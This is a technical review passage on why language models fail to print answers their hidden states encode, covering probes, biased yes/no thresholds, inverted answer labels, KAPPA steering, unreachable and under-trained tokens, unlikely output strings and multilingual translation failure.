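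### Values given earlier in the prompt

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied what they call procedural hallucinations, in which a model fails to report a value that its prompt contains. In one task, the prompt assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and the model must give the first key's value. In the other, the prompt assigns several values to the same key in turn, and the model must give the first value. There are about 50 possible values, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

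The researchers distinguish between outputs that aren't possible values and outputs that are possible values but wrong. They trained probes on the second kind of error, using the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B.

| Task | Filler tokens after each value | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on wrong-value errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| One key, several values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
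| One key, several values | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The 74% is the best of four results and excludes the 36% of errors in which the model named no possible value, but it is still far above chance. In the middle of the network, the same kind of probe was right only 8% of the time, so the correct value becomes readable at the last token late in the computation. If the value had been there early and then been erased, probe accuracy would have fallen in the later layers instead of rising.

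Karim and colleagues also copied activations from runs the model got right into runs it got wrong. Across three model families, late attention layers tended to restore the right value and late MLPs tended to corrupt it. This suggests that attention supplies the right value while the MLPs strengthen a competing one. The model can still output the right value. In the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

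### Overwriting compared with an unread direction

Both this account and Garcia's start from a count that a probe can read, but they differ on how far it gets. Write the lead of the right number over the printed one as

margin = s + b

where b is the contribution of the suspect late block and s is everything else. If a late block overwrites the answer, s favours the right number at every length and b outweighs it. If the output rows do not read the count, s hardly changes with the count, and even a small bias in any layer can decide the answer.

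| Measurement | Overwriting | Unread direction |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens before the last layers | The right number leads, then falls behind | The right number leads no more often than chance |
| Replacing the late block's output | Answers follow the count | Answers still ignore the count |
| Retraining the output rows | Helps only if the count survives in the last hidden state | Helps |

The last row does little to distinguish the accounts, because the count usually survives. In Llama-3.2-3B, it could still be predicted from the final layer with an R² of 0.93. *RepProbe* (2026) found that probes on the last layer of video-language models count repeated actions far more accurately than the models' answers do. In such cases, a late block has outweighed the correct answer without erasing it, and retrained rows could compensate for a constant push towards the wrong number.

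Replacing the block while keeping the original rows is more informative. The experiment should use one model and many lists in which count and length vary independently, and replace the suspect block's output with its average over all the lists, so that the replacement carries no information about any one list. If the answers then match the count across the range, the block was overwriting the count. If they don't, the experiment must also replace other late blocks before it can rule out overwriting, because Llama-3.2-1B printed 8 even without the block that seemed to write the 8.

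So far, the evidence for the two accounts comes from different models. Venkatesh's averaging test on Llama-3.2-3B supports overwriting, but it used only six lists. Garcia's lens results for Qwen3-8B show little sign of overwriting.

Neither account explains every miscount. Newer small models count short lists well, and *The Position Curse* (2026) reports 96% accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B and 100% for the 9B version on lists of up to 20 items. But when the items were identical, Dai and Fan found a median counting limit of 50 and a maximum of 627 among the models where they could locate one. Just past that limit, their probes recovered the exact count at most 11% of the time at any layer tested, less often than the models printed it. At those lengths, there seems to be no exact count for a late layer to overwrite or for the output rows to miss.

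## Answers lost to a biased threshold or an arbitrary label

A model can rank right answers above wrong ones in its logits and still give the same reply every time, if all the scores lie on one side of the threshold. Villuri and colleagues found this error in a small model that judged logical arguments, and corrected much of it by subtracting one constant from the logit margin. They conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence is good on the logic task, but other tasks have gaps that no threshold can explain, some in models of similar size.

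### Correct ranking, wrong threshold

Suppose a model judges four conclusions, two of which follow from their premises. It answers YES when the YES logit minus the NO logit is above zero.

| Does the conclusion follow? | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 3 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.9 | YES | 0.9 | YES |
| Yes | 3.3 | YES | 0.3 | YES |
| No | 2.7 | YES | −0.3 | NO |
| No | 2.1 | YES | −0.9 | NO |

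The margin's AUC is 1, but the model is right only half the time. The average margin is 3 with a standard deviation of 0.67, so it is about 4.5 standard deviations above the threshold of 0. Subtracting 3 from every margin corrects both errors without changing the ranking.

Villuri and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B on 600 arguments with valid conclusions. They also made an invalid version of each conclusion by changing one element of its meaning, usually by turning a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. The model answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions. Its margins in favor of YES averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but they still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. A probe on the model's hidden states had an AUC of 0.964 on forms of argument that were absent from the probe's training data.

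To correct the answers, the researchers subtracted a constant from the margin. They fitted the constant on 29 of the 30 forms of argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every form. Subtracting about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. The remaining errors occur because the margin is higher for some invalid conclusions than for some valid ones. The probe separates the two better and was right 89.8% of the time.

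Subtracting the median margin also gave 81.0% accuracy and required no labelled answers. But this works only because half the conclusions in the test are valid, and the share of valid conclusions is usually unknown outside a balanced test. The constant also depends on the prompt's wording. When the researchers applied a constant from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

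Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as subtracting the constant. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUC hardly changed (from 0.880 to 0.893). The examples also changed the order of the margins, since the rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79 and a pure shift would give 1. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, which no threshold on the original margins could achieve.

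The bias towards YES does not come from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the base version of the 4B model had almost none.

The idea of correcting a misplaced threshold goes back to *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which found that GPT-3 favours answers that appear often in the prompt, appear near its end or are common in the training data. On one sentiment prompt, raising the probability threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

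To estimate the bias without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the text to be judged with "N/A". GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for this empty input, although 50% would be neutral. Their method divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input. With two answers, this is the same as subtracting a constant from the margin:

ln(0.618 / 0.382) ≈ 0.48

The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on their tasks. On the logic task, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to only 55.9%, and the estimated offset varied by two standard deviations across placeholders. The model's bias towards YES therefore seems to depend on whether the prompt contains a real argument.

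### Telling a biased threshold from a missing answer

Chance-level answers can have other causes. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes by comparing the margin's AUC with a probe's.

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Misaligned | Near 0.5 | High | Change the hidden states or the output rows |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | None by reading the existing states with a linear probe |

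The count direction that Garcia found in Qwen3-8B is nearly perpendicular to the digits' output rows. If it does cause the counting errors, it would belong to the misaligned regime.

As a control, the researchers used a task on which the comparison should find nothing. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of moves on a grid, such as "move 3 units left", and asked whether a stated final position was correct. Every wrong position was the correct endpoint of another list, so the position alone did not indicate whether the answer was correct, and a probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500. The model again answered YES every time.

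| Task for Qwen3-0.6B | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logical conclusions | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Final position after 2 to 3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Final position after 4 to 6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer paths, both measures are close to chance, so the comparison correctly shows little to recover. This is a good reason to trust the comparison, because a method that found a hidden answer on every task would be useless.

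The shorter paths are a problem for the claim that most hidden knowledge is in the logits. The probe's AUC is 0.204 above chance and the margin's is 0.087 above, or 43% as much, compared with 83% on the logic task. Villuri and colleagues describe the short paths as a smaller version of the logic result, but by this rough measure they are closer to the misaligned regime, and moving the threshold could not help much. The 1.7B model did have a threshold problem on the same kind of task. The margin's AUC was 0.799, and a fitted constant raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

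### Prompt wording and model size

Villuri and colleagues then varied the phrasing of the question, the answer words and the order of the options for five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. If the margins follow a normal distribution with a mean two standard deviations above zero, about 98% of the answers are YES. Accuracy on a balanced test then cannot exceed about 52%, however well the margin ranks the conclusions.

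Rewording the prompt moved the threshold a lot but changed the ranking only a little. Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUC. For Qwen3-4B, fitting a separate threshold for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2. Much of the model's apparent sensitivity to wording therefore came from the shifting threshold.

The larger Qwen3 models did not need the repair on the main prompt:

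| Model | Free answers | Limited to YES or NO | With fitted threshold | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Limiting the model to those two words raises its accuracy from 85% to 94% with no fitted parameter. Villuri and colleagues present the same rise as another success for the one-parameter repair, but the threshold contributed nothing to it.

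The probe's small lead in AUC at 4B and 8B can also understate its relative advantage, because both AUCs are near their maximum. At 8B, the margin misorders 2.0% of the pairs and the probe 1.1%, a 45% reduction in errors, compared with 68% at 0.6B. The relative advantage therefore shrinks much less than the difference in AUC does, although the difference at 8B is only just distinguishable from zero. In the 4B model, a probe gave the right verdict on about 52 of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged, but it must have misjudged about 30 that the model got right, since its overall accuracy was only 1.8 points higher.

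Biased thresholds also occur in much larger models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. The researchers used a fixed rule to compute how much each tool would help. Of the 21 models whose thresholds they could estimate well, 18 answered Yes less often than the rule warranted. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds on opposite sides of the correct value, so size alone does not determine the bias.

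Some of this apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues separated this preference from reluctance to use the tool by also asking whether using it would be a mistake, so that "No" meant "use it". Suppose a model's threshold for using the tool is 3.5 with the normal question and −2.5 with the reversed one. The average, 0.5, measures its reluctance to use the tool, and half the difference, 3, measures its preference for "No". In three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, this preference for "No" accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution.

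*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports biases towards answer words and positions in ten frontier models, with a different pattern in each. But moral dilemmas have no answer key, so these biases can't be counted as lost correct answers.

### Labels attached to the wrong verdict

Villuri and colleagues used arbitrary labels in their other 30 prompt combinations, where the model had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, the margin of Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that an invalid conclusion scored higher than a valid one in 97% of the pairs. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them.

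No threshold can correct for reversed letters. Suppose the margins in the four-conclusion example were swapped, so that the invalid conclusions had margins of 3.9 and 3.3 and the valid ones had 2.7 and 2.1. Subtracting 3 would make all four answers wrong. The best threshold would give every conclusion the same answer and be right half the time, and Villuri and colleagues' fitted threshold indeed left accuracy at about 50%. Swapping the letters as well as moving the threshold would work, but someone would need a few labelled examples to discover the reversal.

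This case fits none of the three regimes, because the margin's AUC is far below 0.5. The model may be treating "A" as "yes" despite the instruction, possibly because lists of options often put the positive answer first. Nobody has tested this explanation on these prompts.

Ordinary answer words can have the same problem. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true or false. The test had 748 pairs of one true and one false statement. Laubrock reports how well the answers separate them as

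d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means that the ranking is inverted. The table converts the results for two base models back to AUC.

| Base model | Probe | Margin, question first | Margin, statement first | Margin after fine-tuning, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
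| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Both base models answered "False" almost every time, as a model with a biased threshold would. Moving the threshold could have improved OLMo 2's answers when the question came first, but it could not have corrected Apertus's answers, because Apertus gave false statements higher margins than true ones.

Laubrock's transfer test suggests a reason. A probe trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated ones backwards in both base models. Its direction seems to encode whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the negation. If the models' answers follow the same direction, a true statement such as the one about Bokaro would look false. Laubrock did not check statement by statement whether they do.

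Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, corrected the ranking in both models. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B ranked the statements perfectly without it, so not all models this size invert the ranking.

Laubrock also found inverted rankings after fine-tuning, when models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Assistant versions of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B favored the answer "AI" more strongly for some human texts than for the AI texts, while probes separated the two groups. This is weaker evidence of a lost answer because simple classifiers that counted words did as well as the probes, and probes trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages backwards in several models. The probes had learned from labels which style belonged to an AI in each collection, and the models were not given those labels.

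A training experiment supports this reading. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. The AUC of its answers rose from 0.48 to 0.94 on other newspaper texts but fell from 0.51 to 0.34 on chat messages. The model had learned to use a signal in its hidden states, but that signal indicated AI authorship only for some kinds of text.

### Competing wordings and multiple choice

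When a question has more than two possible answers, each may need its own correction. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) noted in *Surface Form Competition* that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle".

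Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the phrase, while "puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0002. The ratios are 100 and 10, so the correction selects "whirlpool bath". On a logarithmic scale, the division subtracts a separate constant from each option's score.

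The correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It did not help on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. There the model scored 53.5% with the correction and 77.2% with a method that only adjusts for length.

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains to removing the competition between wordings, but their own test is weak evidence for this. For questions about cause and effect, they reversed the task so that the model scored the same sentence after each option, and different wordings no longer competed. If they are right, uncorrected probabilities should then do better than in the original task, but they did so in only four of eight models, tied in one and did slightly worse in three.

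According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition from unlisted strings cannot change which answer option leads if their total probability is smaller than the gap in probability between the top two options, because even adding all of it to one option would leave the same option in first place.

Asking for the letter or number of an option avoids most of this competition, but probes still often do better than the printed answers. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same hidden states. Their knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and their prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose. They measure the gap in three ways:

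- the knowledge probe's accuracy minus the model's accuracy
- the share of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model choose the same option
- the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σ p_M log(p_M / p_K), where p_M and p_K are the probabilities that the model and the knowledge probe give to each option. It is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ.

They then changed the hidden state so that the prediction probe's scores would match the knowledge probe's. Let the columns of W be the prediction probe's weights, and let k and p be the scores from the knowledge and prediction probes. The smallest change that makes the scores match is

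h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

This method is called KAPPA. For a simple case with one score per probe, let h be (−1, 2), where the first entry is the prediction score, which gives the model's choice, and the second is the knowledge score, which gives the correct answer. A positive score means option A and a negative score means option B, so the model is about to choose B when the correct answer is A. KAPPA adds 3 to the first entry, which makes h (2, 2), and the model now chooses A. Fixed steering vectors, like those that failed on Ming Liu's medical questions, add the same shift to every input, whereas KAPPA computes a new shift for each input.

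Park and colleagues made much larger changes than the ones in this example. They multiplied the knowledge scores by 30 when they changed one layer and by 10 when they changed several. With a factor of 10, the example would end at (20, 2). The table shows accuracy with changes at six layers.

| Benchmark | Model | Printed answers | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
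| | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| BBQ-Age (bias about age) | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, science subjects | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.4% |

The gaps are large on tests of truthfulness and bias, small on mathematics and almost absent on science. KAPPA can also reduce accuracy when the probe is less accurate than the model. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B answered 63.5% of questions correctly and its knowledge probe 56.6%. With KAPPA, the model's accuracy fell to between 53.0% and 61.3%.

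KAPPA's success shows that the chosen directions can change the model's answer. It adds little evidence that the model already had the right answer, because the method writes the probe's prediction into the hidden state, and any accurate outside classifier could supply the same prediction.

On BBQ, the probe may also have learned a convention from its labelled examples. "Undetermined" is the correct answer to about half of the questions, but Llama chose it 13% to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38% to 51%. This resembles a biased threshold against one kind of answer. A constant for each letter could not correct it, because the researchers varied which letter "undetermined" had.

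Park and colleagues attribute the gap to the angle between the two probes' directions. In Llama, benchmarks with larger angles had more disagreement between the probe and the model, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Qwen2.5, the correlation was 0.62 and not statistically significant. Some correlation is bound to occur because when a model answers nearly every question correctly, as on an easy science test, the two probes train on nearly identical labels and should find similar directions.

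A version of KAPPA fitted on multiple-choice questions raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% when the model wrote its answers without seeing any options. The gain is small, but it cannot come from choosing option letters more accurately.

### How much hidden knowledge is already in the logits?

Villuri and colleagues' claim has some support beyond yes-or-no questions. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's test of Pythia-1.4B, the candidates' logits were also about as informative as the final hidden state. But the claim does not hold for Gekhman and colleagues' factual questions, where the probe ranked candidate answers better than the model's own yes-or-no judgments did. A biased threshold cannot explain that difference, because each comparison was between answers to the same question, and adding a constant to the model's yes-no margin would not change their ranking. It also cannot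 explain the inverted answers to Laubrock's negated statements.

There is less evidence for models above 8 billion parameters. Park and colleagues still found a gap of about 10 points in Qwen3-32B, which answered 79.5% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, compared with about 89% for the knowledge probe. They did not fit a classifier to the logits of the four options. Training one on the same labelled questions as the probe would show how much of the gap requires access to the hidden states.

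## Rare tokens, unreachable tokens and answers in other languages

A model can also fail to express an answer because it can hardly produce the token or string of tokens the answer requires. At the extreme, the geometry of the output head prevents a token from ever having the highest logit. Researchers have found such tokens only in small language models and a few translation systems. Unlikely strings and poorly supported languages cause many more errors, but most studies of them do not show that the model had the complete answer.

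### Tokens that can never have the highest logit

The output head of Qwen3-8B sets 151,936 logits from a hidden state of only 4,096 numbers. Suppose the logits for many contexts fill a matrix L, with one row per context and one column per token. Then

L = H Wᵀ

where H contains the last hidden states and W the output rows. The rank of L is at most the width of the hidden state, so once 4,096 independent logits are fixed, all the others follow from them. The model therefore cannot produce every possible set of probabilities. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

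A two-dimensional example shows how the limit could keep a token from ever having the highest logit. Suppose that each hidden state has two numbers, so the output rows of four tokens are points on a plane. A is at (4, 0), B is at (0, 4) and C is at (−4, −4), and D is inside the triangle they form, at (1, 0). The hidden state is an arrow from the origin, and the token whose point lies furthest in the arrow's direction has the highest logit. Whichever way the arrow points, at least one corner of the triangle lies further in that direction than D, so D never has the highest logit.

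The same result follows from the numbers. The row for D is a weighted average of the others, ½A + ¼B + ¼C, so its logit is the same average of their logits:

logit_D = ½ logit_A + ¼ logit_B + ¼ logit_C

An average can't exceed the largest number in it. Even the hidden state (1, 0), which points in D's direction, gives D a logit of 1 and A a logit of 4. Making the hidden state ten times as long raises these logits to 10 and 40.

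Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved this for any number of dimensions. The triangle becomes the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the output rows. For any token strictly inside the hull, some token on the boundary is always at least as probable, so the inside token can never have a probability above 50%.

They looked for such words in small recurrent language models trained on Wikipedia text. They classified 6,155 words as interior in a model with hidden states of 50 numbers, and 2,064 in a model with hidden states of 200. They took the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities anywhere in the training text. On average, these peaked at 0.004% in the narrower model and 0.113% in the wider one, while the top 500 other words peaked at 44% and 99%. A model that only counts three-word sequences gave the interior words average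 peaks of 21% and 12%, so they were fairly predictable in some parts of the text.

The contrast in probabilities is more reliable than the word counts, because the search was approximate and Demeter and colleagues tuned it to classify at least 1,000 words as interior in every model.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test. Token t can win only if some hidden state h satisfies

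(w_i − w_t) · h < 0 for every other token i

Linear programming either finds such an h or proves that none exists. The researchers also allowed for the constants that some models add to the logits. They found no unreachable tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models. Nearly all of these were stray characters or garbled fragments. Two were recognisable word stems, but the models could write the same words with other tokens. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the test to two more transformer language models and found no unreachable words.

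Unreachable tokens are rare because hidden states have many dimensions. A hidden state that points along a token's own output row is often enough to give that token the highest score. Even along one of Qwen3-8B's short digit rows, the longer row for the space or the newline could outscore the digit only if the cosine between the two rows were above 0.79. Another hidden state might still give the digit the highest score in that case. Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens among 10,000 random rows once the width passes about 30. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) also notes that in high dimensions, random points are likely to all be corners of their convex hull, even when there are many more points than dimensions.

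The bottleneck restricts the complete ranking of tokens much more than it restricts which token ranks first. For instance, with four tokens and two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, showed that even a random output head can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens.

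Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are in principle enough to make any token the most likely one, with any probability. If the 151,936 rows were spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, every row would be a corner of the hull. But neighbouring rows would be so close together that the hidden state would have to be nearly 6 billion units long to put one token 5 logits ahead of the next. A token can therefore be reachable in principle but very hard to reach through training.

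Godey and Artzi argue that the output head does make learning harder. During training, the error signal has one number for each token in the vocabulary and passes back through the head to reach the hidden state. In five model families, they found that 95% to 99% of the signal's magnitude is lost in this step. They also trained a transformer with hidden states of 576 numbers on a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. It learned the pattern with a small vocabulary but failed with 131,072 symbols.

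This is weak evidence of a bottleneck in learning. The text was fixed at 41 million tokens, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary (1,024 symbols) and about 300 times with the largest. The model may have failed because it saw too few examples of each symbol. The loss of signal doesn't prove harm either, because most of the lost signal corresponds to logit changes that no change to the hidden state could produce. In a more realistic test, 2-billion-parameter models learned up to 16 times faster with a wider output head. But a wider head can also express more probability distributions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect on learning. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a second route from the hidden state to the prediction, which is meant to reduce both problems.

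### Tokens that training neglected

Vocabularies also contain tokens that almost never appeared in the model's training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string common in the first may be missing from the second. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is one token in the GPT-2 vocabulary. People call such tokens glitch tokens because they can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text.

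Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find these tokens from the model's weights. Each training step moves the rows of all tokens that did not come next away from the hidden state, so the rows of tokens that never come next end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of known unused tokens and look for other rows with a high cosine similarity to that average. Many models also have a separate table of input vectors, where weight decay can shrink the vectors of unused tokens towards zero, so they look for short vectors there.

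They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that repeat a token several times to get the model to repeat it again. A token counted as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. The number of confirmed tokens ranged from 6 in AI21's Jamba to 3,161 in Gemma 2B, and was typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. For OLMo 7B, the researchers also tested every token they could and confirmed 191, compared with 175 from the top 2% alone, so the weights predict well which tokens are under-trained.

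A model may fail to repeat a token because of a fault in the token's input vector or in its row of the output matrix. If the output row is faulty, the hidden state may identify the string correctly while the row gives it a very low logit, which would be a readout failure. A faulty input vector means the model never receives a usable version of the string, so it has no correct internal answer to express. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o printed other text in place of many glitch tokens and then could not distinguish the input from their own wrong output, which suggests a problem with the input.

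*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repair method, provides better evidence. It tested every vocabulary entry in ten models by asking each model to repeat the entry, spell it and count its characters. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17.2% of tokens failed at least one test, as did 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B. These figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's mainly because the tests are harder, and a model can fail to count the letters even in an ordinary word.

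Tang and colleagues left the models unchanged and replaced each faulty input token with several ordinary tokens that spell the same text. For example, "Fortawesome" is a faulty token in one model. When asked about it, the model described a fort-building game, but it correctly described a library of icons when the prompt had a space after "fort". Searching for the best split of each token separately repaired 85% of the faulty tokens on average. Undoing the last merge that creates each faulty token repaired 37% to 41% in the two models they examined most closely, but it broke 6% to 10% of the normal tokens, some of which are built from the faulty ones. For instance, removing "rastructure" also breaks up "Infrastructure".

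The output head was the same before and after the repair, so its rows are not sufficient to cause most of these failures. They could still contribute, because once the input is in pieces, the model can copy it piece by piece without using the undertrained output row. An undertrained row therefore rarely makes a string impossible to write, provided something leads the model to write it with other tokens.

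### Correct answers that are unlikely text

A string of ordinary tokens can also be improbable as a whole. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that training on next-word prediction would make models less accurate when the right answer is unlikely text, even on tasks with exactly one right answer. They tested this with a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When reversing a list of words, it was 97% accurate for likely answers and 53% accurate for unlikely ones.

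The probability of the input had less influence. When GPT-4 put sentences into the same cipher, it was right 21% of the time for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. How common the task is also mattered. The researchers estimate that a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

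These results could come from a lost answer. Suppose the model's internal evidence favours the right string over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong string is 100 times as common in ordinary text. If the model combines the two as probabilities, the odds are

20/1 × 1/100 = 1/5

and the wrong string is five times as likely to appear. The internal evidence would still point to the right answer, and a probe might find it. Dividing out how common each string is, as Holtzman and colleagues did for multiple-choice options, would recover the answer.

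But accuracy would also fall if the model had never decoded the message. It would guess a likely sentence and occasionally be right, but only when the true answer was also likely. The apocalypse example looks more like this. Its first four words have the same lengths as the first four in the message, and the comma is in the same place, but the rest doesn't fit. The model seems to have used the word lengths and punctuation to guess a fluent sentence.

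The study measured only outputs, so its results can't distinguish between these two explanations. Experiments with written reasoning suggest that the model often hasn't decoded the text before it starts writing. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4 decoded no words correctly at most shifts when it had to answer directly, but averaged 32% when the prompt led it through the letters one at a time. If the complete answer had already been in the hidden state, writing the steps would probably have helped less. The steps could still help the model express an answer it had already decoded, though, since each letter is easier to output than an unlikely word.

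In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. The effect persisted: accuracy on the cipher was 47% for the least likely answers and 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers. Because its reasoning was hidden, the researchers could not check whether the right text had appeared in it before the model printed the wrong text.

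Researchers could test this directly by training probes to read each decoded letter from an open model's hidden states, then comparing the probes' accuracy on likely and unlikely answers. If the probes stayed accurate on unlikely answers while the output got worse, the preference for common text would be overriding a correct result. If the probes also got worse, the preference would already be affecting how the model decodes the letters.

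### The right concept in the wrong language

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) examine the internals of language models. They propose that a model answering in a less common language first finds the answer in a form that depends little on that language, often one close to English, and then translates it in the last few layers. If the translation fails, the middle layers contain a correct concept but the model doesn't output the right word.

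The researchers tested this on 400 single English words. They collected translations and synonyms with Google Translate, then asked models to translate the words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages (108 combinations). The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Aya-23-8B, a more multilingual model from Cohere. At each of the last ten layers, they applied the logit lens and checked whether the most likely word was a correct translation into any language except the source language.

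The main measure is the share of wrong final answers for which an earlier layer had the right concept. Suppose a model translates 35 of 100 words correctly, and an earlier layer favoured a correct word in some language for 39 of the other 65. The share is then 39/65, or 60%. Averages over the target languages were as follows.

| Model | Source language | Correct final answers | Errors attributed to failed translation |
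|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Spanish | 39.8% | 68.0% |
| | Hindi | 33.7% | 58.2% |
| | Telugu | 31.6% | 52.1% |
| Aya-23-8B | Spanish | about 46% | 71.6% |
| | Hindi | about 41% | 59.6% |
| | Telugu | about 9% | 17.5% |

Aya's final accuracies are estimates based on the shares in the table and its accuracy at the best earlier layer, which was 84.6% from Spanish, 76.1% from Hindi and 25.3% from Telugu. Aya's Telugu comprehension seems too poor for it to find the concept, so few of its errors on Telugu can come from the second step.

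Failed translation accounted for more than half of the errors in 78% of the language pairs for Llama and 65% for Aya. The share was highest for poorly supported target languages and reached 91% for Llama's translations from Spanish to Marathi. More than 91% of correct answers had also appeared in another language at an earlier layer, and the target language generally became dominant in about the last four layers. Of the correct intermediate words, 49% were in English for Llama and 31% for Aya, and most of the rest were in other widely used languages.

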